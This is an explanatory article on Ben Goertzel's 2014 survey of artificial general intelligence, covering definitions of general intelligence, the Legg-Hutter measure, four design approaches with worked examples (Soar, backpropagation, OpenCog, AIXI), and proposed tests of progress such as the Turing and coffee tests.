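# Ben Goertzel's 2014 survey of artificial general intelligence: its definitions, approaches and expectations

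## What is the 2014 survey, and what does it mean by general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an engineered system that can handle many kinds of task and apply what it learns to unfamiliar situations. Researchers have never agreed on a more precise definition. Ben Goertzel's 48-page *Artificial General Intelligence* surveys the people trying to build such a system, the definitions they use and the designs they favour. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* accepted it in March 2014 and published it on December 30, so it describes the field as it stood at the beginning of that year.

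In the abstract, Goertzel starts from the original goal of AI research, which was to create software or hardware with general intelligence comparable to, and perhaps eventually greater than, that of human beings. The survey then reviews mathematical, engineering and biology-inspired definitions of AGI, sorts existing designs into symbolic, emergentist, hybrid and universalist approaches, and assesses the available ways of measuring success.

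Goertzel wrote the survey as an insider with a design to defend. Goertzel's CV (2021) lists the leadership of OpenCog, an open-source AI project whose design belongs to the hybrid family. The AGI Conference (2014) programme lists Goertzel as the teacher of the OpenCog tutorial that August, after the survey was accepted and before it was published. The field's own association published the survey, and the AGI Society's *General Introductions* still recommends it to newcomers. An insider's knowledge is valuable in a field of unfinished prototypes, but Goertzel's interest in OpenCog may also have shaped the survey. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 essay collection, Wang and Goertzel summarise a contribution in which Goertzel and others argue that architectures that look different are fundamentally compatible and differ mostly in emphasis. That view would suit Goertzel, whose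 own system combines them.

In the abstract, Goertzel calls the AGI community broad and diverse. Two years earlier, he and Wang had described "a small but nontrivial set of researchers" working outside the mainstream, which seems more accurate. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) counted 72 active AGI projects in 37 countries, up from 45 in 30 countries in its 2017 count. Most of that rise came from a wider search, since the institute found 70 projects active in 2017 when it re-examined that year with the newer method.

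### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on the future of AI and nanotechnology. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, quotes the passage.

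The phrase came up again around 2001, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were putting together a book of research papers. The DeepMind framework credits Shane Legg with coining it independently for the book's title. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, which revisits much of the survey's material, Goertzel (2023) recalls a discussion among several of the book's contributors, including Legg, Pei Wang and Peter Voss, and adds that Gubrud's earlier use came to light only later. The two accounts are broadly compatible, but the one that gives Legg more credit comes from DeepMind, which he later co-founded. The term was in use by August 2002, when it appeared in Voss's (2002) *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the book, whose working title was then *Real AI*. The book was published as *Artificial General Intelligence*, and reference lists variously date it to 2005, 2006 or 2007.

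A field formed around the name AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction last updated in February 2026, records a workshop of about 40 people in 2006, regular conferences from 2008 and a journal from 2009. Wang writes that many researchers in the field saw AGI as the original AI, with a "G" added because problem-specific work had taken over the name "AI". Mainstream researchers had turned to separate, well-defined problems in the 1970s and 1980s, after the early grand projects failed. Wang and Goertzel grant that many colleagues welcomed this change because it made the work more rigorous. They object that decades of good theorems and experiments about narrow domains had not moved the field visibly closer to a general-purpose system, and that nobody knew how to combine the pieces.

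### Narrow AI and the core AGI hypothesis

Narrow AI is AI that can do only a specific set of tasks and needs a human to rework it when the task changes. A typical example is a program that plays superb chess but needs a programmer to modify it if the rules change slightly. In a 2023 paper, Goertzel contrasts this with people, who adapt to new goals and circumstances on their own and carry knowledge from one to another.

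Goertzel's paper gives four loose meanings of AGI. The first is having roughly human intelligence. The others are intelligence not bound to a particular set of tasks, the ability to generalise to contexts qualitatively different from any seen before, and the ability to interpret a task flexibly in light of the wider world. Goertzel works with the last three. The vagueness does not trouble him much, because biologists also lack a precise definition of life and still study viruses.

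A general intelligence still has limits. With finite time and memory, any real system, including a person, will learn some things well and others hopelessly slowly. Wang quotes an earlier statement, written with Goertzel, that an AGI need only have "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience." Human-level AGI is best understood as a minimum, meaning AGI that at least matches people in each of the main abilities of human intelligence. It need not resemble a human. Computers already multiply large numbers far better than anyone, so a machine that matched people in all of these abilities would be far better than them at some tasks.

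Goertzel justifies treating AGI as a separate field with what he calls the core AGI hypothesis. The hypothesis is that creating and studying synthetic intelligences with sufficiently broad scope (human-level or greater, for example) and strong generalising ability is "at bottom qualitatively different from" creating and studying ones with significantly narrower scope and weaker generalisation. In a 2023 paper, Goertzel dates this formulation to 2014, though he cites a 2015 encyclopedia article for it, and adds that the idea had been around much longer without a label.

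The hypothesis is about building and studying such systems, so whether a broadly capable machine would refute it depends on how engineers built the machine. The hypothesis would gain support if special-purpose systems kept failing whenever their tasks changed, no matter how many of them engineers combined, and only designs that started from a plan for a whole mind achieved breadth. According to Wang and Goertzel, most AGI researchers expected this and believed that general systems could not come from "simply bundling special-purpose intelligent systems together." Evidence against the hypothesis would be engineers achieving breadth by improving a system built for one job, step by step, with methods that already worked. Goertzel noted in 2023 that many newer enthusiasts, impressed by deep neural networks, expected this instead.

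If steady improvement of a narrow system gets most of the way to general intelligence, and a few added parts, such as a memory or a planner, supply the rest, the wording leaves it unclear whether those parts amount to a difference in kind. A defender could also reply that whatever has been built so far is not "sufficiently broad".

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to the division between general and narrow AI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, she argues that the term "artificial general intelligence" arbitrarily split researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly making little progress on limited aims, even though some of those aims, such as getting computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence. If narrow work contributes that directly to general work, the two are less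 separate than the hypothesis suggests.

### Four ways to say what general intelligence is

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 definitions. Goertzel's 2023 paper, drawing on his 2015 article, groups the main approaches to general intelligence, four of which matter most here.

The pragmatic approach focuses on what a system can do for people. It follows a proposal by Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, that human-level AI would have to be able to do most of the tasks humans perform for pay. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, is practical in a similar way, but Nilsson had no interest in deceiving people. He wanted to build one educable system that could learn thousands of jobs, rather than thousands of special-purpose systems. His test doesn't require this, since a collection of unrelated narrow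 programs could in principle automate most paid work. The difference would matter to the AGI community, though not to an employer.

Psychologists try to identify the abilities that underlie performance. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general factor, *g*, lies behind people's results on many different mental tests. The evidence is that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences instead lists separate ones, including linguistic, musical, spatial and interpersonal intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Legg and Marcus Hutter, points out that the two theories need not conflict, since *g* can sit at the top of a hierarchy with specialised abilities below it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) bases a scored test for machines on a related scheme of ten broad abilities.

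Applying any of this to machines is risky, because abilities that correlate across a human population may not correlate in a machine built and trained quite differently. So, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues, an excellent IQ score does not justify conclusions about abilities outside the test, and failing at something obvious does not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. Goertzel remarks that psychology has no agreed way to decide even whether cats are smarter than dogs.

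The mathematical approach defines intelligence without reference to humans. Legg and Hutter looked for what ten psychologists' definitions had in common. Each definition describes an individual dealing with an environment it does not fully know beforehand, and each includes some notion of success. Legg and Hutter summarized these features as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This definition treats the reasoning, planning and memory listed in other definitions as ways to achieve goals, and a machine might achieve them in other ways.

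Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* gives an adaptationist definition of intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources." Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't penalize an agent for the computing power it uses, so an agent with unlimited computing power can score highest. Wang makes the shortage part of the definition because a system that already knew everything and had unlimited time would have nothing to adapt to.

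These disagreements led Goertzel to different verdicts on the chatbots of mid-2023, such as GPT-4. These were large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text and then usually trained further to follow instructions. By Nilsson's pragmatic standard, Goertzel judged that a model of this type with a somewhat firmer grip on reality, connected to suitable interfaces and machinery, could count as quite close to human-level AGI. By Wang's standard, he judged the same technology far behind any individual person, because it adapted only to relatively minor variations on its enormous training data. Nilsson's test concerns the jobs people do now, so a model that does more paid work automatically makes progress on it. That model makes progress on Wang's test, which concerns what happens when the jobs change, only if it also copes better with what its training left out.

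Wang finds the same split in the word "general". Some take it to mean able to solve every problem humans can solve, which makes LLMs look like the right path. Others take it to mean able to solve every computable problem, which points to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent. Wang takes it to mean that a system can try any problem it can represent, without a guarantee of solving it.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

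Only the mathematical approach yields a formula. Legg and Hutter picture an agent and an environment taking turns: the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward stays within a fixed bound. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight.

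Some such weighting is unavoidable because, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains, there are infinitely many environments of unlimited complexity, which rules out a plain average. Favouring the simple ones also builds in Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the same facts. The formula is hard to apply in practice because no procedure can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats it as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly, and offers a workable substitute.

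A toy case with three environments shows how the formula behaves. Suppose both agents earn nothing anywhere else.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist earns | Generalist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The generalist scores 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.03125), or about 0.244, and narrowly loses. That is already a little odd for a measure of general intelligence: an agent that is useless in two environments out of three beats one that is decent in all of them, because its one success happens to come in the simplest. (The generalist would need to earn about 0.615 in each to draw level.)

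Exchanging the K values of A and B reduces the weight of the specialist's only good environment to 0.125, so the specialist's score falls to 0.125. The generalist earns the same in both environments, so its score stays at 0.244. The ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

Such an exchange can happen because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. K is therefore defined relative to a reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. For many purposes the choice of machine is harmless, because any such machine can run a translator of fixed length for another's programs, so switching machines changes K by no more than a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that when predicting a computable sequence of bits, the switch adds at most a constant number of errors. But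 in Legg and Hutter's formula K is in an exponent, so a change of a few bits becomes a multiplying factor. In the toy case, one bit either way was enough to cause the exchange.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015), the latter of whom helped devise the measure, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They take any computable policy, meaning a fixed rule for choosing actions, and construct an environment that behaves normally while an agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program and therefore takes up most of the weight, so an agent that departs from the policy loses nearly all of its potential score. Choosing machines in this way can bring almost any computable policy, even one that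 repeats a single action, arbitrarily close to the maximum score, and bring an AIXI agent designed around a different machine arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective."

One can reply that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter call one of their other constructions unnatural, and nobody would expect a trap environment to have an especially short program on an ordinary machine. The natural remedy is to require an ordinary machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports that Legg and Hutter suggested something like this, for instance using the machine with the fewest internal states. One could also require that some standard machine be able to simulate the chosen one with a short program, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* observes that the same question then arises about the standard machine. *Universal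 Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) still describes the choice of machine as "highly nontrivial." A sensible convention would probably rule out the most extreme reversals, but it would do little to settle close contests like the one between the specialist and the generalist, where two reasonable machines can give different rankings.

Goertzel's alternative weights environments, and the goals an agent might pursue in them, by their relevance to the situations of interest. It also counts the resources an agent uses. Suppose the makers of a household robot give A, B and C weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The specialist then scores 0.2 and the generalist 0.6. But if the generalist needs four times as much computing power, dividing by resources lowers its score to 0.15, below the specialist's. This measure avoids the arbitrary choice of machine, but someone still has to choose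 the weights, and a mining company with other jobs in mind could rank the same two robots in the opposite order.

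## What are the four approaches, and how does each work?

Goertzel's survey describes four broad approaches to building artificial general intelligence. A symbolic system manipulates explicit symbols according to rules. An emergentist system runs simple low-level processes, such as those of a neural network, and its builders expect reasoning and language to arise from them. A hybrid system combines symbolic and emergentist parts. A universalist designer starts with an agent that would be optimal with unlimited computing power and scales it down until it can run.

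### Where the classification comes from

In the 2023 paper, Goertzel credits the first three classes to *Cognitive Architectures*, a short survey that Duch, Oentaryo and Pasquier wrote for the 2008 AGI conference. He added the universalist class himself. Vernon, Metta and Sandini had already sorted the field into cognitivist, emergent and hybrid systems a year earlier. Duch and colleagues extended that division by describing the memory and learning typical of each class, according to Kotseruba, Avella Gonzalez and Tsotsos (2016) in *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research*.

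*Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier chapter by Goertzel and Pennachin in the book that launched the term AGI, divided AI into eight categories: symbolic, symbolic with a focus on probability or uncertainty, neural net-based, evolutionary, artificial life, program search, embedded and integrative. In the newer scheme, the first two are symbolic, the next three are emergentist, program search is roughly universalist and integrative systems are hybrids. "Embedded" has no obvious counterpart. The shorter list is easier to use, but it groups neural networks with simulated evolution, although they learn in very different ways.

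### Symbolic: one decision in Soar

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is a cognitive architecture, meaning a fixed design of memories and processes that a system uses to perceive, learn, reason and act. The Soar manual illustrates it with a toy task in which the program must stack three blocks that start on a table, with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom.

Soar holds its picture of the current situation in working memory, as a set of three-part statements such as "block 1, name, A" and "block 1, is on, table". Its skills are if-then rules in a separate long-term memory. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, breaks each decision into five phases:

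1. Input: Soar adds whatever its sensors report to working memory.
2. Elaboration: every rule whose conditions match the situation fires, in parallel with the others. One rule infers that a block with nothing on it is clear. Other rules then propose operators, which are possible actions. All three blocks are clear, so Soar gets six proposals, one for putting each block on each of the other two. Further rules can attach preferences, for example that one move is better than another.
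3. Selection: once no more rules fire, a fixed procedure reads the preferences and picks one operator.
4. Application: suppose Soar picks "move B onto C". Rules for that operator now record that B is on C and no longer on the table. The earlier inference that C is clear disappears automatically, because the rule behind it no longer matches.
5. Output: Soar sends any commands to the motors, and the cycle starts again.

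The manual's program has no basis for choosing among the six moves, so it picks one at random. Only one of them, B onto C, begins the shortest solution. Three moves are then legal, and one of them finishes the tower, so the program has a 1 in 18 chance of succeeding in two moves. A programmer could make a two-move solution certain by adding one rule that gives priority to putting a block where it belongs once the block beneath it is in place.

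If Soar has no such rule and isn't set to choose at random, it reaches an impasse and opens a substate, a smaller problem whose goal is to settle the choice. There it can simulate the moves, find that B onto C leads towards the goal and return a preference for it. A learning process called chunking then compiles the result into a new rule, so Soar doesn't have to repeat the search. Impasses also arise when no rule proposes an operator, or when Soar has chosen one but can't carry it out directly. Soar handles all impasses with the same cycle, so it needs no separate planning module.

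These systems are good at planning and reasoning, and people can read the knowledge stored in them. According to Kotseruba and colleagues, however, the initial rules take considerable work to write, and the systems lack the flexibility needed for perception and changing surroundings. *CogPrime Overview*, the OpenCog project's account of its own design, ranks Soar among the most comprehensive attempts at AGI but finds "significant shortcomings and lacunae" in it.

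There is also an old worry that the labels have no meaning within the architecture, since Soar would run identically if the programmer called the blocks "chandeliers". In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), Laird answers that a symbol gets its meaning from how the agent derives it from perception, connects it with other symbols and uses it to act. This answer is fair for a robot that sees its blocks, but less convincing for the toy program, which receives its blocks from a programmer. Laird's broader defence is the hypothesis that the human mind has enough regularities above the level of neurons for a designer to reproduce what it does without copying the neurons.

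### Emergentist: how a neural network learns from errors

A layered neural network consists of units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. It learns by changing these weights and contains no hand-written rules.

The smallest possible case has one input, one middle unit and one output. The first weight is 0.5 and the second is 0.8. If the input is 2, the middle unit receives 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the output is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If the correct answer was 2, the output is too low by 1.2, and training the network requires calculating how much each weight contributed to that error.

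The standard method, backpropagation, starts at the output and works backwards. The second weight carried a signal of 1, so its share of the error is 1.2 × 1 = 1.2. To reach the first weight, the error passes back through the second connection and shrinks to 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The first weight carried a signal of 2, so its share is 0.96 × 2 = 1.92. The network then moves each weight by a small fraction of its share, say a tenth. The weights become 0.692 and 0.92, and the same input now gives about 1.27, which is closer to 2. Training repeats this over many examples. Real networks can have billions of weights, and their units also apply a non-linear function to the signal, because extra layers would add nothing without it.

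This procedure includes no explicit grammar or logic, but emergentists hope that a big enough system of this sort will develop whatever grammar and logic it needs. Other emergentists simulate the brain in more biological detail, or evolve programs by mutation and selection. Artificial-life researchers try to produce perception and action from simple ecological mechanisms, and developmental roboticists want a robot to build up its abilities through experience, as an infant does.

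In 2015 Goertzel judged that emergentist systems were sometimes very strong at recognising patterns, associative memory and learning from reward, but that nobody had yet shown how to get abstract reasoning or complex language from a purely emergentist system. By 2023 he had withdrawn the part about language, since LLMs handle complex language well. Kotseruba and colleagues add that knowledge spread over a whole network is hard to inspect, and that new learning can damage old learning. In the example, this could happen because a second task would have to adjust the same two weights.

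Defenders can point out that the brain reasons abstractly and is made of neurons. This shows that such a system is possible, but it gives an engineer little guidance on how to build one. Goertzel notes that neuroscientists still don't clearly understand how the brain handles the nested abstractions of mathematics or of long sentences. "No one has yet shown" was also a weak argument, as the withdrawal illustrates, because it was based only on what people had built by 2015 and was no reason to expect the next network to fail.

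### Hybrid: OpenCog's shared graph

Combining symbolic systems with neural networks makes sense if the former reason well but perceive badly and the latter do the reverse. Researchers have built such hybrids since the 1990s (*Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models*). Hybrids were the most common type among the 86 architectures that Kotseruba and colleagues reviewed in 2016. Designers divide the work between the symbolic and neural parts in different ways. CLARION, for instance, stores explicit facts as symbols and practised skills in subsymbolic form.

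OpenCog integrates its logical, neural and evolutionary methods more closely than most systems do, because they all work on one store of knowledge. The store is a metagraph, a network in which a link can join any number of items, including other links. An item might be a concept, an event or a piece of a program. Each item has numbers for the strength of the system's belief in it, the amount of evidence the system has about it, and how much attention it should currently get.

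As an invented example, suppose someone asks an OpenCog robot to prop a door open. The logical component searches for a chain of links from some object in the room to "holds a door open" and finds none. The evolutionary component can then generate many small programs, each a guess at what makes a good doorstop, and score them against episodes in the robot's memory. It keeps the best, varies and recombines them, and scores again. If the winning program is "is heavy", the system adds the link "heavy things hold doors open" to the graph, with a strength of, say, 0.8.

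The logical component can then estimate whether an object will hold the door. The vision network has labelled one object a brick, and the graph already records that 90% of bricks are heavy, so the chance that this brick is heavy and holds the door is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The other 10% of bricks are light, and if about 11% of light objects hold a door, they add another 0.01. The robot therefore gives the brick a 73% chance of working and goes to fetch it.

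The logical component could in turn help the evolutionary search, which has far too many programs to try, by ruling out all those that depend on an object's colour. OpenCog depends on this mutual help, which Goertzel calls cognitive synergy, because without it the design is just three ordinary AI methods sharing a database.

The hybrid approach is also most vulnerable where its components have to work together, which is a smaller version of the problem Wang and Goertzel saw in mainstream AI. "Is heavy" translates easily into a link in the shared graph, but much of what a neural network learns can't be translated this way. Something in the system must also recognise when a component is stuck and choose another to call. OpenCog's defenders would reply that the shared graph exists for this purpose, since it lets components exchange half-finished work as well as final answers. That is a reasonable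 argument for the design, but only a working system could show that the benefit outweighs the extra work of translation.

### Universalist: from Solomonoff to AIXI

The universalist approach starts from a general method for predicting how any sequence will continue, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The method considers every computer program whose output begins with the data so far, gives each a weight of 2^(−length in bits), and adds up the weights behind each possible continuation.

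Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit. One prints "01" forever and is 5 bits long, so its weight is 1/32. The other prints 010101 and then only 1s. It is 8 bits long, so its weight is 1/256. The first program has eight times the weight of the second, so the predictor gives a probability of 8/9 that the next bit is 0. If the next bit is 1, the first program is ruled out. Goertzel summarizes the idea as the shortest program being the best predictor. That is roughly right, but the full method also gives longer programs a small weight.

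Hutter's AIXI turns this predictor into an agent. Its programs are candidate worlds, which take the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. AIXI keeps every program that would have produced its whole history so far. When it has one action left to take, it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × r(q, a)

where the sum runs over the remaining programs q, ℓ(q) is the length of q, and r(q, a) is the reward that q would return for a.

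Suppose two programs remain, of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 80% and 20% of the total. Going left earns a reward of 1 under the first program and nothing under the second, so its expected reward is 0.8. Going right earns nothing under the first and 3 under the second, so its expected reward is 0.6, and AIXI goes left. If going right earned 5 instead of 3 under the second program, its expected reward would be 1.0, and AIXI would go right even though that program still has only 20% of the weight. When more actions remain, AIXI has to plan through the whole tree of possible actions and responses, weighing the programs in the same way.

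No computer can run AIXI, because finding the programs that fit its history would require running every possible program, and some of them never finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify these in advance. Hutter's remedy, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs up to a length *l* and gives each a time limit *t*. A computer could run this version, but far too slowly to be useful, since the work for each action grows as t × 2^l. With a length limit of 100 bits, less than thirteen characters of text, there are about 10^30 programs to try.

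In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and others published a version that does run. It replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict the next observation from the recent past, and it samples possible futures at random instead of examining them all, as AIXI would. The resulting agent is general, though on a very small scale. With no knowledge of the rules, it learned to do well at noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and several small mazes. In a version of Pac-Man where it saw only its immediate surroundings, it learned to keep off the walls and showed some skill in escaping ghosts, but its play was well short of the best possible.

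Goertzel calls AIXI the optimally intelligent agent "in an abstract sense" and thinks well of some attempts to scale it down, particularly Arthur Franz's derivation of several practical learning algorithms as special cases of AIXI-style program search. He still considers this work far from a practical route to AGI. Without extremely clever approximations, the approach would need a system far larger than even LLMs, and he thinks such approximations would be new approaches in themselves. The Pac-Man agent supports this view, because its success came mostly from the choice of models and the sampling.

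Universalists can reply that an ideal is useful even if nobody can build it, because it shows what an approximation leaves out. But the ideal depends on the same arbitrary choice of reference machine as Legg and Hutter's measure, which weakens this reply.

### Does the classification hold up?

Soar is the standard example of a symbolic system, but Goertzel's 2023 paper lists its later versions as hybrids because they use neural networks for perception and action around a symbolic core. Even without the neural networks, Soar attaches numbers to its symbols, such as how recently and how often it has used an item, and it can learn from reward. Laird avoids calling these numbers "subsymbolic" because the word can also mean the machinery that implements symbols. Whether Soar is symbolic or hybrid therefore depends partly on how the terms are defined. If any mixture counts as hybrid, most serious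 systems are hybrids, and the label does little to distinguish them.

Goertzel's own boundaries have also changed. *A world survey of artificial brain projects, Part II* (2010), which he co-wrote, treats developmental robotics as a separate class, alongside symbolic and emergentist architectures.

The universalist class has a different problem, which is that its label describes where a system's designer started, while the other three describe what is inside the system. Someone could scale AIXI down by using a neural network as the predictor, and the result would be universalist in origin but emergentist in mechanism. A person examining only the finished program might never guess its origin. The label still has some use in a survey of research communities, because people who start from AIXI read different papers and prove different theorems.

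Other authors have divided the field differently. Kotseruba and colleagues describe a scheme by Ron Sun that sorts architectures by their modules and how these communicate, and one by Wayne Gray that sorts them by purpose. Kotseruba and colleagues kept the traditional three classes, partly because Sun's scheme needs details that developers often don't publish. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, consider even the names of architectures too coarse. Soar and its contemporary ACT-R both run on if-then rules, but ACT-R chooses among its rules by their estimated usefulness, while Soar relies on impasses and substates. Fan and Lan therefore compare individual mechanisms by what triggers them, what they change, what happens when they fail and whether they learn. This is far more useful to an engineer who wants to reuse a mechanism than a label for the whole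 architecture.

*The Artificial Scientist* (2021) compares logicist, emergentist and universalist approaches and concludes that AGI needs "a unified or hybrid approach". The choice between unified and hybrid suggests another way to classify designs, by the number of principles they rest on. AIXI has essentially one, predicting with short programs and maximising reward, and a plain neural network trained by backpropagation also has one. OpenCog deliberately combines several, as does Soar, with its separate memories and several kinds of learning. This classification groups AIXI with the neural network, although Goertzel's scheme puts them in different classes. It reflects a disagreement over whether general intelligence comes from one powerful idea applied on a large scale or from many parts that fit together. The core AGI hypothesis is compatible with either view.

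## How would the survey recognise AGI, and can progress towards it be measured?

In the survey's abstract, Goertzel concludes that a human-level AGI may be relatively straightforward to recognise once it is built. His example tests are the Turing test and having a robot graduate from elementary school or university. He considers measures of partial progress "more controversial and problematic." Goertzel (2008), in *AGI Intelligence Testing*, had already called incremental progress much subtler to assess, and had proposed a series of preschool-style tests for machines that control a real or simulated body.

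### Recognising a finished AGI

Since Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950, people have interpreted it in many ways, some much harder to pass than others. *What is AGI?*, an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the demanding version expected for the $100,000 Loebner Prize. A program would have to fool half the judges in 30 minutes of free conversation while also interpreting sound and images.

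Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran an easier version of the Turing test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted by text with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a human persona, judges picked it 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Without the persona, the figure fell to 36%. Judges picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's words back into questions, 23% of the time.

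The persona made GPT-4.5 better at imitating a human but presumably no more intelligent, so the jump from 36% to 73% is a reason to distrust this version of the test as a sign of human-level AGI. Longer conversations and expert judges would make the test harder, but someone would have to decide how long and how expert, so "relatively straightforward" seems optimistic.

The robot student is a better test. In 2012, as MIRI quotes him, Goertzel said he would accept that an AGI existed when a robot could enrol in a human university, take classes "in the same way as humans" and get its degree. LLMs can already pass many degree-level examinations, but examinations are only the last and easiest part of the test. A student arrives knowing little of the subject and has to build the second year's material on the first, whereas an LLM has usually absorbed the subject before the course begins. The robot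 would also have to find the laboratory, share a project with classmates and remember in spring what a lecturer said in autumn. A model could get full marks in every final exam without doing any of this. The full test has the drawback of taking several years to run.

### Tests along the way

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in a 2007 interview that he doubted a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Twelve researchers, including Goertzel, turned the remark into a test in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap that grew out of a 2009 workshop. The householder has agreed to the visit but knows nothing about robotics. The robot has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions,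 but nobody may physically help it. It should cope if it has knocked at the wrong door, and it should know that a percolator needs its top but a drip pot doesn't.

Workshop participants proposed other scenarios. In one, a system reads a story and retells it as a film sequence, or watches a cartoon and describes it in words. In another, it works through the grade-school reading curriculum, starting with picture books in which the pictures convey much of the plot. In a third, it must learn a wide range of video games, including some its developers have never heard of, using only the picture, the sound, the controls and the score.

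Researchers disagree about whether a narrow program could pass these tests. Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, thought the coffee test extremely difficult to cheat, because the only economical way to pass it would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. But Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, list coffee-making, story understanding and video games among the tests that divide the field. For each test, some researchers believe it captures the crux of AGI, while others suspect that a specialised system could pass it. Goertzel and Wigmore saw no way to settle such disputes except to have many people try very hard for a long time.

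Experience suggests that narrow programs can pass tests thought to require general intelligence. MIRI recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it was still a narrow program. Google's early driverless cars relied on precise maps of almost every road they might use, a shortcut that few people in the 1960s would have foreseen.

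Robots have made progress on parts of Wozniak's coffee test. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. That November it reported that a later model, π*0.6, could make espresso on a professional machine the robot had practised with. The full test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar home and to talk with a stranger about where the filters are.

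An obvious defence against specialised systems is to test many abilities. The roadmap lists 14 areas of competence, from perception and memory to social interaction and building things, and recommends a few dozen related tasks that cover all of them. Adams and colleagues concede that a developer could respond with a "big switch statement", a crude program that hands each task to another program specialised for that kind of task. They hoped to discourage this by choosing broad families of tasks, many of which involve learning.

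### Why a half-built AGI might fail every test

Goertzel and Wigmore, who were both working on OpenCog, suspected that the difficulty lay in general intelligence itself rather than in a lack of clever tests. They hypothesised that any human-level AGI depends on cognitive synergy, as OpenCog does. If such a system needed ten components, it would perform at human level with all ten, but it would be badly impaired with eight and might hardly be able to do anything with only six or seven.

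That alone would make an unfinished AGI look unimpressive. Goertzel and Wigmore also suppose that, for any given task, a much simpler program can do far better than the six components, an idea they call "tricky cognitive synergy". This would make the unfinished AGI look worse than its competitors. The idea could be true because a component that has to cooperate with many others is harder to build, or more complicated, than one that works alone. Both possibilities matched their experience with OpenCog.

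Which system scores higher depends on the tasks tested. Suppose, for illustration, that the six-component system scores 5 out of 100 on every task, while a narrow program scores 80 on its own task and 0 on all others. The narrow program wins on its own task, but over a set of 20 tasks it averages only 4, slightly below the six-component system's 5. However, 20 such programs, one for each task, would average 80 if combined with a switch that selects the right program.

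Secrecy would stop the switch from working, since nobody can write a program for a task they haven't seen. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes something like this, a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge designs the work and the machine learns what it is only when the test begins. The bundle of narrow programs would then score close to 0, but the six-component system would still score 5, despite having 60% of its parts. Secret and varied tasks can keep narrow systems from scoring too well, but they can't make a partial AGI's score reflect how advanced it is, and if Goertzel and Wigmore are right, no test design can.

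They admit that they have proved nothing. The number ten is only for illustration, and they expect that there are many routes to AGI with different parts. Synergy itself is an assumption, and so is the stronger claim that a simple program always beats the incomplete system. In support they mention the field's long failure to agree on a test, which could have other causes, and their work on a single design. They also suggest that two-thirds of an AGI may be of as little use as two-thirds of a human brain. Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, commented under the article that planning and working memory depend on many brain areas acting together, but that damage to one small area can cause a rare and specific symptom. People with brain injuries often lose one ability and keep most of the others, which is not how the ten-component system behaves. Removing parts from a finished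 AGI would test the hypothesis directly, but it would come too late to help the people building one.

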